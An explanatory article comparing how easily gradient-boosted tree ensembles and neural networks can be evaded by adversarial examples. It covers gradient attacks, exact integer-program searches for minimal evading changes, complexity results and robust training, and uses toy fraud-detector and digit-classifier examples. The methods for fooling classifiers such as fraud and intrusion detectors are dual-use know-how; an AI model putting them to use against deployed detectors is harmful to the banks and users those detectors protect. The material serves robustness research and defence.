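# Evasion of gradient-boosted trees compared with neural networks

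## Tree ensembles, evasion attacks and the belief that trees are safer

Gradient-boosted trees are machine-learning models that classify an input by adding up the outputs of many small decision trees. An attacker can make a small, deliberate change to an input that causes either boosted trees or a neural network to misclassify it. Researchers call this evasion and the altered input an adversarial example. Most research on evasion concerns neural networks, and the standard attacks on them follow a gradient, the derivative of the model's error with respect to each input feature. A decision tree has no useful gradient, so some researchers have expected boosted trees to be harder to evade.

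Boosted trees are used in settings where people have a reason to evade them. In *AI's impact on banking*, Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025) report on workshops that European banking supervisors held with 13 banks. These banks relied mainly on tree-based models for credit scoring, and on both trees and neural networks for fraud detection. The supervisors warn against generalising from this small sample. According to the accompanying slides, the ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), the fraud detectors include gradient boosting, and banks sometimes automate decisions on small retail loans. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) describe tree ensembles as widely deployed in production for security, where classifiers flag phishing addresses and network intrusions.

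Trees appeal most for tabular data, which is data in rows and named columns, such as loan applications. Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* that deep networks often match boosted trees on this data but rarely beat them, and need far more data and computation. The retail-banking study *Beyond Churn* (2026) adds practical reasons for choosing XGBoost, a popular boosting program: it handles missing values without extra work and trains quickly on ordinary processors.

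### How a tree ensemble reaches a decision

A decision tree passes an input through a series of comparisons. Each internal node compares one feature with a threshold and sends the input one way if the feature's value is below the threshold and the other way if it isn't. The path ends at a leaf, which holds a number. A tree with a single split is called a decision stump.

Take a toy fraud detector with two features, the amount of a payment and the age of the account, each running from 0 to 1. It consists of three stumps:

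| Feature and threshold | Output below the threshold | Output at or above it |
|---|---|---|
| Amount, 0.5 | −0.4 | +0.6 |
| Account age, 0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 |
| Amount, 0.8 | −0.2 | +0.4 |

A payment with amount 0.6 and account age 0.7 gets a score of 0.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 = +0.1, and a positive score means fraud. In general, the score is f(x) = T₁(x) + … + T_K(x), where each T is one tree, and the class c(x) is 1 if f(x) > 0 and −1 otherwise. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2016) uses this form. Real ensembles are much larger. The XGBoost models that Rajhans and Khawarev trained have 100 or 200 trees, each up to five or six comparisons deep.

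Boosting builds trees one after another, and each new tree reduces the error left by the sum of the earlier ones. The "gradient" in the name describes how the loss, a number that measures the model's error, would change if the model's *score* changed. The algorithm uses this gradient to fit the next tree. An attacker wants to know how the loss changes with the *input*, which boosting does not provide. A random forest, the other common tree ensemble, trains its trees independently on random samples of the data and averages their outputs.

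When trees are summed or averaged, the score is constant within each rectangular region of feature values and jumps at the region's edges. In the toy detector, for example, every payment with an amount from 0.5 up to 0.8 and an account age of at least 0.3 scores exactly +0.1. In a neural network, by contrast, a small change to one feature usually changes the output a little, because each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and passes them through simple functions. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes derivatives for training a network, can also compute the derivative of the loss with respect to every input feature at once.

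### What counts as a small change

Kantchelian and colleagues state evasion as an optimisation problem. Given an input x, find the change δ that solves

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to c(x + δ) ≠ c(x).

If the model classifies x correctly, any δ that meets the condition causes an error. The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of the change. Four norms are common, and the table applies them to two changes to a four-feature input, one that moves a single feature by 0.5 and one that moves all four by 0.2.

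| Norm | What it measures | (0.5, 0, 0, 0) | (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Number of features changed | 1 | 4 |
| L1 | Sum of the absolute changes | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| L2 | Euclidean length | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| L∞ | Largest single change | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Of the two changes, the single large one is smaller under L0 and L1 but larger under L2 and L∞. A model can therefore look robust under one norm and fragile under another. L0 suits a fraudster who can falsify only a few fields on a form, while L∞ suits an attacker who can shift every pixel of an image slightly. L∞ is useless on yes-or-no features because any change has size 1.

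The numbers also depend on how the experimenters scale the features. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, map every feature to the range from 0 to 1, so an L∞ change of 0.3 covers 30% of the range. Rajhans and Khawarev express changes in standard deviations, so 0.3 is often a far smaller change. Some experiments also restrict the attacker to plausible inputs. Djilani and colleagues require an altered loan application to obey the rules of its domain, such as a ban on negative salaries.

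Researchers report robustness in two ways. One is the size of the smallest change that evades the model, which is the input's distance to the decision boundary, usually averaged over many inputs. The other is robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly when an attacker can change each input by at most a budget ε. The distances determine the robust accuracy. Suppose a model classifies four of five test inputs correctly, and those four are 0.02, 0.08, 0.15 and 0.40 from the boundary. At a budget of 0.1, the model still classifies two of the five correctly, so robust accuracy is 40%. At 0.3, it is 20%. Rajhans and Khawarev average accuracy over budgets from 0 to 0.3 into a single Robustness Index.

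Both figures depend on the quality of the attack. An attack that misses an adversarial example makes the distance look too long and the robust accuracy too high. An exact search avoids this error, as does certification, which proves that no change within the budget alters the class. With any weaker method, a good result may be due to a poor attack rather than a robust model.

### Gradient attacks and why they stall on trees

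The simplest gradient attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It takes one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL).

Here ∇ₓL is the list of derivatives of the loss L, one for each feature, and the sign function keeps only whether each is positive or negative. If the derivatives are 2.0 and −0.7 and the budget ε is 0.1, the attacker adds 0.1 to the first feature and subtracts 0.1 from the second. The sizes of the derivatives don't matter because an L∞ budget lets every feature move by the full ε.

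On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, Goodfellow and colleagues used a single FGSM step with a budget of 0.25 to raise the error rate of a simple linear classifier to 99.9% and that of a neural network to 89.4%. FGSM is designed for speed, as *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out. It doesn't look for the smallest change, so it gives a poor estimate of the distance to the boundary.

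Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step. The attacker moves by a smaller amount α, recomputes the gradient at the new point, and pulls the result back into the allowed region whenever it strays outside:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ))),

where Π stands for the pulling back. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the runs ended at very similar loss values. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do significantly better. That made PGD a natural yardstick for networks, but the conjecture leaves out attacks that do without gradients.

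FGSM and PGD both fail immediately on the toy fraud detector. The payment at (0.6, 0.7) lies inside a rectangle where the score is constant, so the derivatives of the score and the loss are zero for both features. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM returns the payment unchanged and PGD adds zero on every round. A random start moves the payment, but the derivative at the new point is almost certainly zero too. At the thresholds, the score jumps and has no derivative. Researchers use the term "obfuscated gradients" for cases where adversarial examples lie close by but the gradient does not lead to them.

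A tree ensemble gives an attacker no gradient to follow, even in a white-box attack. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US standards institute NIST, describes a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its structure and parameters. For a tree ensemble, that includes every threshold and leaf value.

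In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals and usually works by sending it inputs and observing the outputs, which may include scores or only classes. A finite-difference attack changes the features slightly and estimates a gradient from the resulting changes in the score. A search attack tries changes and keeps those that help. The attacker can also train a separate model, called a surrogate, make adversarial examples against it, and send them to the target. Adversarial examples transfer if they also fool the target.

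### The case for trees

Boosted trees have no useful gradient, which rules out gradient-based attacks, the easiest to run and the best developed, and people still present this as a defence. Zaman and Shahzad (2026), in *SHIELD-IDS*, added the boosting programs XGBoost and LightGBM to a network-intrusion detector partly because their flat outputs make them "structurally opaque to gradient-based adversaries". Their experiments do not test this directly, because they aimed FGSM at a neural network and a finite-difference attack at a random forest, and attacked no boosted model.

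A better argument starts from the fact that a tree ensemble's output is flat between thresholds. Goodfellow and colleagues blamed adversarial examples on the nearly linear behaviour of neural networks. In a linear model with n features and an average weight of size m, an FGSM step shifts the output by εmn. With 784 pixels, an average weight of 0.1 and a change of only 0.01 per pixel, the shift is about 0.78, so many invisible changes add up to a large one. In a tree ensemble, changes that cross no threshold have no effect on the output, even if they touch every feature. Goodfellow and colleagues also observed that a simple linear model cannot stay constant around its training points and still give different points different outputs, which a tree ensemble can do. They suggested that more strongly nonlinear models would resist better, but their example was the radial basis function network,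 whose units respond mainly to inputs near a stored point. They ran no experiment on trees, so extending the suggestion to trees is an inference from their argument.

Flatness seems to help against accidental damage. In the sensor-failure benchmark *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (2026), XGBoost had the best average rank under corrupted inputs, and CatBoost, a third boosting program, was close behind. Neither had any special defence. But sensor failures are not chosen to cause the worst possible error, and a model that resists random errors can still be vulnerable to attack. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on digits with random noise of ±ε on every pixel, it still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples.

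Another argument for trees comes from complexity theory. Kantchelian and colleagues proved that finding an exact evasion is NP-complete in the worst case, so nobody should expect an efficient method that works on every ensemble. Like the missing gradient, this result concerns how hard it is to find an evading change. Flatness is the only argument for trees that bears on whether such a change exists near the original input.

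Chen and colleagues wrote that the non-smooth, non-differentiable and sometimes interpretable character of trees "might lead to the belief that they are more robust" than deep networks, a belief they disputed. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow were more sympathetic to the idea in an earlier paper, *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016). They trained five models of each of several types on separate sets of 10,000 digits, then counted how often adversarial examples made against one model fooled another of the same type. The rate was above 94% between logistic regressions, which are close to linear, and at least 49% between neural networks. Decision trees resisted better, as did nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label an input by the most similar training examples. Papernot and colleagues suggested that the robustness of both "could simply stem from their non-differentiability".

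They offered this as a possible explanation but did not test it. The trees were single trees, without boosting, and they were resistant only to examples made on other trees. When the examples came from other types of models, the decision tree was the most vulnerable target in the study.

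## What a zero gradient says about the distance to a wrong answer

A gradient describes how a score responds to infinitesimal changes in the input, while the distance to the boundary concerns changes of a definite size. In smooth models the two are related. For a linear classifier with score f(x) = w·x + b, the gradient is the weight vector w, and the smallest L∞ change that brings the score to zero is |f(x)| divided by the sum of the absolute weights. If the score is 2 and the absolute weights add up to 40, the boundary is 0.05 away. This formula doesn't apply to tree ensembles, because their scores change in jumps. Using it anyway would mean dividing by a gradient of zero, which would put the boundary infinitely far away. The intuition that a model without a gradient has no errors nearby relies on much the same step.

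### Boxes and jumps

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, describe a tree by the boxes that its leaves occupy. At the root, the box is the whole feature space. Each comparison cuts the box at a threshold on one feature and leaves the other features alone. What remains at a leaf is a range for each feature, and every input within those ranges gets the leaf's number. In an ensemble, an input lands in one leaf of every tree, so its score depends on which boxes overlap at that point. The overlap of several boxes is itself a box. The toy fraud detector, with its two thresholds on the amount and one on the account age, has six of them:

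| Amount | Score if account age is below 0.3 | Score if account age is 0.3 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.9 |
| From 0.5 up to 0.8 | +0.9 | +0.1 |
| 0.8 or more | +1.5 | +0.7 |

Three payments with an account age of 0.7 and amounts of 0.51, 0.6 and 0.79 are in the same box, so they have the same score of +0.1 and the same gradient of zero. To evade the detector, a fraudster must lower the amount by just over 0.01, 0.10 and 0.29 respectively. The score is also a poor guide to distance. A payment with amount 0.8 and account age 0.2 scores +1.5, fifteen times as much, but is only 0.01 farther from the boundary than the payment with amount 0.79.

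The leaves' boxes give the distance to a wrong answer without any gradient. The smallest change that puts an input in a leaf's box moves each feature that lies outside its range to the nearest edge and leaves the rest alone. For a single tree, Chen and colleagues compute this change for every leaf that predicts another class and keep the smallest, which takes time proportional to the size of the tree.

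An ensemble is harder because the attacker has to choose one leaf from each tree, and the chosen boxes must have a point in common. Ten trees with 16 leaves each allow about a trillion combinations. Chen and colleagues proved that if every pair of chosen boxes overlaps, they all share a point, which lets a program build valid combinations tree by tree. They also showed that the search remains manageable when the data have very few features, however many trees there are.

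### One score, two distances

Suppose a classifier has 100 features and one decision stump for each. A stump votes +1 if its feature is at or above the threshold and −1 if it is below, and the score is the sum of the votes. For an input A, 60 stumps vote +1 and 40 vote −1, so the score is 20. Fifteen of the 60 features with +1 votes are 0.01 above their thresholds, and the other 85 features are at least 0.2 from theirs.

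An attacker lowers 11 of the 15 close features by 0.011 each. Each flipped vote lowers the score by 2, so the score falls by 22 to −2 and the class changes. Ten flips would also be enough, because a score of exactly 0 counts as the negative class here. The change measures 0.011 under L∞, 11 × 0.011 = 0.121 under L1, and √11 × 0.011 ≈ 0.036 under L2. If the features were pixels with the usual 256 brightness levels, each altered pixel would change by less than three levels.

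Another input, B, also gets 60 positive and 40 negative votes, but its 60 positive features all lie at least 0.2 above their thresholds. Its score is 20 and its gradient is zero, as for A. The attacker must still flip at least ten votes, and each flip requires changing a feature by at least 0.2. Evasion therefore requires a change of at least 0.2 under L∞, 2 under L1 and 0.63 under L2. Under L∞, B is about twenty times as far from the boundary as A.

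Replacing each stump's jump with a smooth curve, tanh((x − τ)/0.01), where τ is the threshold, shows what the missing gradient contributes. The curve rises from −1 to +1, mostly within about 0.02 of the threshold. For input A, each of the 15 close features now contributes tanh(1) ≈ 0.76, and the others still contribute almost exactly +1 or −1, so the score becomes 11.4 + 45 − 40 ≈ 16.4. The slope is about 42 for each of the 15 close features and practically zero for the other 85, so the gradient identifies the features the attacker needs. An FGSM step of 0.011 against the smoothed model lowers all 15, and the *original* ensemble's score for the altered input is 20 − 30 = −10.

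Smoothing hardly moves the boundary. The original ensemble changes its class once the close features fall by a little over 0.01, and the smoothed one once they fall by about 0.0135. Smoothing turns a useless gradient into an accurate guide but leaves the distance nearly the same, so the missing gradient wasn't keeping A safe. Some attacks on real ensembles also smooth the trees first.

### Why training leaves thresholds close to the data

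Whether real inputs look more like A or like B depends on where training puts the thresholds, and ordinary boosting doesn't favor B, because its loss depends only on the label and the score. Andriushchenko and Hein's *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* uses the exponential loss, which gives a correctly classified input with a score of 20 a loss of e⁻²⁰, about two billionths, wherever the thresholds are. Boosting therefore rewards a large margin in the score, which is weak evidence of a large margin in the input.

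As Chen and colleagues point out in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, most tree-growing algorithms also ignore the distances between training points when they choose a split. They try features and thresholds and rate each pair by how well it sorts the points into two groups. The paper gives an example with ten points and two features. A horizontal split, on one feature, classifies eight points correctly, and a vertical split, on the other, classifies seven. Ordinary training picks the horizontal split because its accuracy is higher, 0.8 against 0.7. But all ten points lie close to the horizontal line, so an attacker with a small L∞ budget can push every correctly classified point across it and reduce accuracy to 0. The vertical split keeps its accuracy of 0.7 under the same attack.

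Chen and colleagues constructed the figure to make the point, so it doesn't show how often this happens, but it seems hard to avoid on dense numerical data. If 10,001 training values of a feature are spread between 0 and 1, the gaps between neighbours average 0.0001, and any threshold between two neighbours is within half a gap of one of them. An ensemble of a hundred trees, each five comparisons deep, can also have 3,100 thresholds. Spread over 30 features, that is about one threshold every 0.01 along each feature, although many are on branches that a given input never reaches.

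Crossing a threshold near the root of a tree can affect the prediction more than flipping a stump's vote. Moshkovitz, Yang and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation*, note that the left and right subtrees can be completely different models, so a small change in the feature at the root can swap one model for the other. They conclude that decision trees are not robust by default.

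In their measurements on single trees, the distance to the boundary varied widely between datasets. They scaled all features to run from 0 to 1 and averaged the L∞ distance over correctly classified test inputs. For ordinary trees, the average was 0.00 to two decimals on a spam dataset and 0.08 on a diabetes dataset, both with only numerical features. On six datasets with only yes-or-no features, it was 0.50. This high figure is an artifact of putting the threshold for a yes-or-no feature halfway between 0 and 1, since any real change to such a feature has size 1.

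Ordinary training can produce thin margins even when the data allow wider ones, because its objective does not favor wide margins. Andriushchenko and Hein compared normally trained boosted stumps and trees with robustly trained ones on a small two-dimensional example. Both kinds of model classified every training point correctly, but the normal models' boundaries passed very close to some points, while the robust models' boundaries left wide gaps. In their digit experiments, too, normally trained trees often put thresholds near 0 or 1, the values that most pixels take, although safer thresholds were available.

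### How small votes add up

Flipping one vote lowers input A's score of 20 by only 2, so no single feature matters much. The attack works because an L∞ budget lets the attacker move every feature at once, and the effects add up. Having more features makes this easier. If an ensemble of 10,000 such stumps gives an input a score of 20, the attacker still needs only ten flips, so only one feature in a thousand has to lie just above its threshold.

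Goodfellow and colleagues' linearity explanation for neural networks relies on the same summation. The table compares the stumps with a linear model that has 100 weights of size 10 and the same starting score of 20. Each entry is the lowest score an attacker can reach.

| L∞ budget | Linear model | Stumps, input A | Stumps, input B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 15 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.011 | 9 | −10 | 20 |
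| 0.05 | −30 | −10 | 20 |

The linear model loses points steadily as the budget grows. The stumps lose nothing until the budget reaches the nearest thresholds, and then input A loses 30 points at once. Flatness therefore protects A completely at a budget of 0.005, but at 0.011 A is worse off than it would be under the linear model.

Kantchelian and colleagues cite their results on trees as evidence against the linearity explanation, because boosted trees are extremely nonlinear yet were easier to evade than neural networks. This is good evidence that a model can be fragile without being linear. It doesn't show that Goodfellow and colleagues were wrong about networks, since different models can be fragile for different reasons.

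The stump ensemble and the linear model both compute a score by adding one term for each feature. In *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) write the stump ensemble's score as g₁(x₁) + … + g_d(x_d), where each term is a step function. In a linear model, each term is a straight line. An attacker can therefore push each term in the harmful direction without changing the others. The analogy is weaker for deeper trees, because each leaf depends on several features together and a change that helps the attacker in one tree can hurt the attack in another.

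Knowing the harmful direction matters as much to an attacker as the size of the change. Suppose random noise moves every feature of input A up or down by 0.011, with equal odds. Each of the 15 close votes then flips with probability one half. Ten or more flip in about 15% of cases, whereas an attacker who knows which way to move each feature by the same amount succeeds every time.

### Hard to find is not the same as far away

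The proof that exact evasion is NP-complete can look like a separate reason to trust trees. It starts from 3-SAT, a classic hard problem. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "x₀ or not x₁ or x₂", and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause at once. Kantchelian and colleagues turn any such list into a tree ensemble:

1. Each variable becomes a feature, and a value above 0.5 stands for "true".
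2. Each clause becomes a tree that checks the clause's variables one after another. Exactly one path through the tree makes the clause false. For the clause above, it is the path on which x₀ is false, x₁ is true and x₂ is false.
3. The leaf at the end of that path holds minus the number of clauses. Every other leaf holds +1.

With 13 clauses, an input that satisfies them all scores 13. If an input violates one clause, that clause's tree contributes −13 and the other twelve contribute at most 12, so the score is at most −1. The ensemble therefore gives some input a positive score exactly when the 3-SAT problem has a solution. A fast method for finding positive inputs in any ensemble would solve any 3-SAT problem fast, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. Checking a proposed input is fast because it takes only one run through the trees, so the problem is in NP.

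The proof concerns whether a positive input exists at all, and it doesn't involve distance. If the clauses in the ensemble just described have a solution, and a negative-scoring input has every feature at 0.499, then an evading input lies within an L∞ change of 0.002, because a change that small can reach every combination of true and false. Finding that input is still as hard as solving the 3-SAT problem. If every feature starts at 0 instead, the same solution is just over 0.5 away, but the search is no harder.

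The argument from hardness also doesn't show that trees are safer than networks. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) report in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties is NP-complete for networks built from ReLUs, units that output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input through unchanged. Each unit has two modes, so a naive search over a network with n units splits into 2ⁿ cases. This hardness doesn't protect networks from attack, since Goodfellow and colleagues fooled one on most of their test digits with a single FGSM step.

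NP-completeness describes the worst case, which an attacker rarely faces. Katz and colleagues proved properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, because their program could ignore many of the units during the search. Kantchelian and colleagues also note that the ensembles ordinary training produces may be easy to evade in practice. An attacker can also use any evading change that fits the budget, even if a smaller one exists.

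The choice of norm makes the gap between hardness and distance especially clear. Wang and colleagues list how much work it takes to decide exactly whether an evading change exists within a budget:

| Model | L∞ | L0 | L1 or L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single tree | Linear time | Linear time | Linear time |
| Sum of stumps | Polynomial time | Nearly linear time | NP-complete |
| Sum of deeper trees | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |

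Under L∞, the attacker can treat each feature of a stump ensemble separately, which also makes exact certification fast. Under L1 or L2, all the features share one perturbation budget. Each threshold crossing uses some of that budget, depending on the distance to the threshold, and changes the score by some amount. Choosing the best set of crossings is then the knapsack problem, which is to pick the most valuable items that fit in a bag. (In the 100-stump example, every crossing changes the score by 2, so the attacker can simply cross the nearest thresholds first.) The model, the input and the boundary are the same under every norm, so switching from L∞ to L2 makes the search harder but does not protect the model.

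In *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2024) design boosted trees that are easy to check. Once their algorithm has used a threshold in one tree, it bars later trees from using nearby thresholds on the same feature. If these thresholds are always more than twice the attacker's budget apart, the attacker can exploit each feature in at most one tree. The worst case for the ensemble is then the sum of the worst cases for its trees, and an exact check under L∞ takes linear time.

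The easily checked ensembles were mostly at least as robust as ordinary ones, which is evidence against the idea that being hard to check makes a model safe. On the task of telling the digits 2 and 6 apart, with an L∞ budget of 0.03, the easily checked model had a robust accuracy of 97%, and the ordinary model's was somewhere between 75% and 95%. Both had a clean accuracy of 99%. In one of the exceptions, on two types of clothing image with an L1 budget of 0.15, the easily checked model had a robust accuracy of 66%, compared with 72% for the ordinary one. Calzavara and colleagues attribute this to the easily checked model's smaller size.

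The range for the ordinary model is wide because the checking program ran out of time on many inputs, so nobody knows whether those inputs are safe. The difficulty of checking leaves robustness uncertain but does not make the model robust. The difficulty also varied between datasets. In a separate comparison on 500 inputs, with ensembles of matching size, an existing checker took 3,448 seconds for an ordinary ensemble on the clothing images and no more than 4 seconds for one on the digits. Calzavara and colleagues had no clear explanation for the speed on digits, except that an NP-hard problem can be easy in particular cases.

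### Whether more data would help

Thresholds might sit too close to the data because the data are limited. In *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?*, Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2020) studied what happens as the number of training examples grows without limit. They began with a favourable case in which inputs from different classes are always more than 2r apart, so a classifier that is perfectly accurate at a budget of r exists. They then examined which methods find it.

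Their main theorem covers methods that classify an input by a weighted vote of the training examples. It requires the total weight of distant examples to shrink to zero, both at the input itself and at every point an attacker could move it to. Nearest-neighbour classifiers satisfy this, even with a single neighbour, if the number of neighbours is a vanishing share of the training set. Kernel classifiers, in which an example's weight falls smoothly with distance, also satisfy it if the weight falls fast enough and the kernel narrows as data accumulate. For both, robust accuracy approaches 100% at any budget slightly below r.

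Histogram classifiers cut the space into equal cells, split the crowded cells further and label each cell by a vote of its examples. They can fail under attack. In the counterexample, a single feature has positive inputs spread evenly from 0 to 0.25 and negative inputs from 0.5 to 1. The cell from 0.25 to 0.5 contains no data and is negative by default, so the boundary lies right against the positive inputs. An attacker with a budget of 0.1 can push any positive input above 0.15 across it, so robust accuracy is 80%, however many examples there are. One stump with its threshold at 0.375, the middle of the gap, would have a robust accuracy of 100%.

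Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri also tested the theory on "half moons", an artificial dataset of two interlocking crescents. Without noise, the robust accuracy of a one-nearest-neighbour classifier rose towards 100% as the training set grew, while that of the histogram converged to about 50%. They think the histogram did worse because its cells shrink as data accumulate, which brings empty cells with the default label closer to the positive inputs.

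In these results, a method's robustness on well-separated data depends on where it puts the boundary in the empty space between the classes. A one-nearest-neighbour classifier and a histogram both give the same answer throughout a region and then jump, so both have a gradient of zero almost everywhere, but only the nearest-neighbour classifier becomes robust. A classifier with a smooth Gaussian kernel has a usable gradient and also becomes robust. Non-differentiability, which Papernot and colleagues suggested might explain the robustness of both decision trees and nearest neighbours, therefore doesn't account for these differences.

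The theorem requires the weights to depend only on the positions of the training examples, not on their labels, but ordinary tree learning, including boosting, uses the labels to choose splits. A tree that puts its threshold midway between the two classes would solve the one-feature counterexample. So neither the histogram result nor the theorem settles whether boosted trees become robust with more data.

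Real classes also overlap more than the favourable case allows. For such data, Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri delete as few training examples as possible to leave opposite classes more than 2r apart, then train as usual. They prove that nearest neighbours and suitable kernels then approach the best possible robust accuracy. A later paper, *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021), sets a different target for overlapping classes and proves that nearest neighbours reach it only if the number of neighbours grows faster than the logarithm of the sample size. As before, kernels succeed under certain conditions and histograms fail on an example.

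Moshkovitz and colleagues prove that if d features run from −1 to 1 and opposite classes are at least 2r apart under L∞, some decision tree with at most 6d/r levels classifies every training point correctly and robustly. The tree cuts each feature into bins of a width comparable to r. It can be very large, because the number of leaves can double with each level. Some problems require a large tree however it is built. When the label depends on whether an even or odd number of features equal 1, any tree with an accuracy of 60% needs a size of at least 0.1 × 2ᵈ, which is over 100 million for 30 features.

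Moshkovitz and colleagues get a small robust model under the stronger assumption that a linear classifier can separate the classes with a margin γ. Their algorithm boosts stumps whose outputs never decrease as a feature increases, so raising a feature can never lower the score. The worst L∞ attack therefore lowers every feature of a positive input by the full budget and raises every feature of a negative one by the same amount. The algorithm applies this shift to the training data before boosting, so a model that classifies the shifted points correctly is robust on the original points to changes of up to γ/2. Boosted stumps, which have no gradient, can thus be provably robust, but the guarantee comes from the margin and the shifted training data.

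On real data the margin is often tiny. Moshkovitz and colleagues examined 13 datasets and removed the points that prevented linear separation. On the three datasets with only numerical features, the remaining margins were 0.0008, 0.0003 and 0.000002 of a feature's range. The first margin is for the diabetes data, where they had to remove 23% of the points, and the resulting guarantee covers changes of at most 0.04% of the range.

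## Exact measurements of the smallest evading change

In 2016, Kantchelian and colleagues introduced a method for computing the exact distance from a given input to a tree ensemble's decision boundary. They used it to compare tree ensembles with a neural network and other models.

### An integer program for tree ensembles

The method turns the search for the nearest evading input into a mixed-integer linear program, in which a solver minimises a weighted sum of variables subject to linear constraints and some of the variables must be whole numbers. An ensemble's output depends only on which side of each threshold the input is on, so the solver assigns a yes or a no to every threshold instead of searching through feature values.

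The toy fraud detector has three thresholds and therefore needs three variables:

- p₁ is 1 if the amount is below 0.5, and 0 otherwise.
- p₂ is 1 if the amount is below 0.8, and 0 otherwise.
- p₃ is 1 if the account age is below 0.3, and 0 otherwise.

The score is then 0.7 − p₁ − 0.6p₂ + 0.8p₃. The payment with amount 0.6 and account age 0.7 has p₁ = 0, p₂ = 1 and p₃ = 0, which gives +0.1 as before. One constraint requires a score of 0 or less, which the fraudster needs to evade the detector. Another, p₁ ≤ p₂, keeps the answers consistent. Without it, the solver could pick p₁ = 1 and p₂ = 0, which gives a score of −0.3 but describes an impossible amount, one that is below 0.5 and not below 0.8.

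Two combinations satisfy both constraints. The first lowers the amount to just under 0.5, which is an L∞ change of just over 0.1. The second also lowers the account age to just under 0.3, which raises the L∞ change to just over 0.4. The solver returns the first combination because its change is smaller.

Deeper trees also need a variable for each leaf. Exactly one leaf per tree must be active, and a leaf can be active only if every comparison on its path has the answer that leads to that leaf. The score is the sum of the active leaves' values. The norm affects only the quantity the solver minimises. An ensemble of 1,000 trees, each four comparisons deep, can have 15,000 thresholds and 16,000 leaves.

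The solver can't try every combination, so it considers them in groups. For each group, it lets the undecided variables take fractional values, which makes the problem easy and gives a lower bound on the distance to any evading input in the group. If this bound is larger than the distance to the nearest evading input found so far, the solver discards the group. When no groups remain, the best input it has found is provably the nearest. Although the problem is NP-complete, Kantchelian and colleagues reported acceptable running times on common models.

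### Seven models on two digits

The 2016 comparison used MNIST images of handwritten 2s and 6s, with 11,876 images for training and 1,990 for testing. Each image has 784 pixels. Kantchelian and colleagues trained seven models:

| Model | Description | Search for the smallest change |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | XGBoost ensemble | Exact |
| Random forest | Independently trained trees | Exact |
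| Linear, L1-regularised | Training penalises the sum of absolute weights | Exact |
| Linear, L2-regularised | Training penalises the sum of squared weights | Exact |
| Convex polytope machine | Two units, each taking the largest of 30 linear outputs | Exact |
| Neural network | Three small hidden layers of tanh units | Best effort |
| RBF-SVM | Scores an input by its similarity to stored training examples | Best effort |

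The two linear models each misclassified about 1.5% of the test images, or about 30. The other five each misclassified four or five images (0.20–0.25%), so their accuracies were practically the same.

The researchers then picked 100 test images that all seven models classified correctly and looked for the smallest evading change to each image. The boosted trees and the random forest were the easiest to evade under all four norms, and the RBF-SVM was apparently the hardest. The neural network and the convex polytope machine were about equally hard to evade. Of the two linear models, the L1-regularised one was much easier to evade, because L1 regularisation concentrates large weights on a few pixels. An early draft of the study reports that changing as few as 8 pixels could evade the boosted trees, while the median for the convex polytope machine was about 15 pixels.

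The published version presents the distances as box plots. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* later gave figures for boosted trees that Chen and colleagues trained on the same two digits, with the same number of trees, depth and step size. They ran the integer program on 100 images, and the smallest evading change averaged 0.064 under L∞, 0.721 under L1 and 0.182 under L2. An L∞ change of 0.064 moves each pixel by at most about 16 of the 255 steps between black and white. An L1 change of 0.721, summed over all pixels, is less than turning one pixel from black to white.

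For a random forest in the same study, the smallest evading change averaged 0.121 in L∞ distance, nearly twice the average for the boosted trees. But the forest also misclassified 1.7% of test images, compared with 0.2% for the boosted trees.

### How far the ranking can be trusted

The ranking is strong evidence that the trees were brittle, but weaker evidence that they were more brittle than neural networks. For the trees, the solver found the true minimum. The distances for the neural network and the RBF-SVM came from PGD under L1, L2 and L∞, and from a pixel-by-pixel search under L0. These methods can miss the smallest change, so the network's true distances may be shorter than reported, which biases the comparison against the trees.

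The results for the convex polytope machine partly address this objection. This model is equivalent to a shallow neural network with two "maxout" units, which output the largest of several linear functions. The solver found its exact smallest evading changes, and they were still larger than those for the trees. So the trees were more brittle than at least one small network, and a weak attack can't explain the difference. The study did not include large or convolutional networks, the usual choice for images.

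The researchers also tuned the models' settings on the test set, to get the best possible model of each type. This makes the test errors somewhat too low, but it probably has little effect on the ranking, since they treated all seven models alike and tuned for accuracy rather than robustness.

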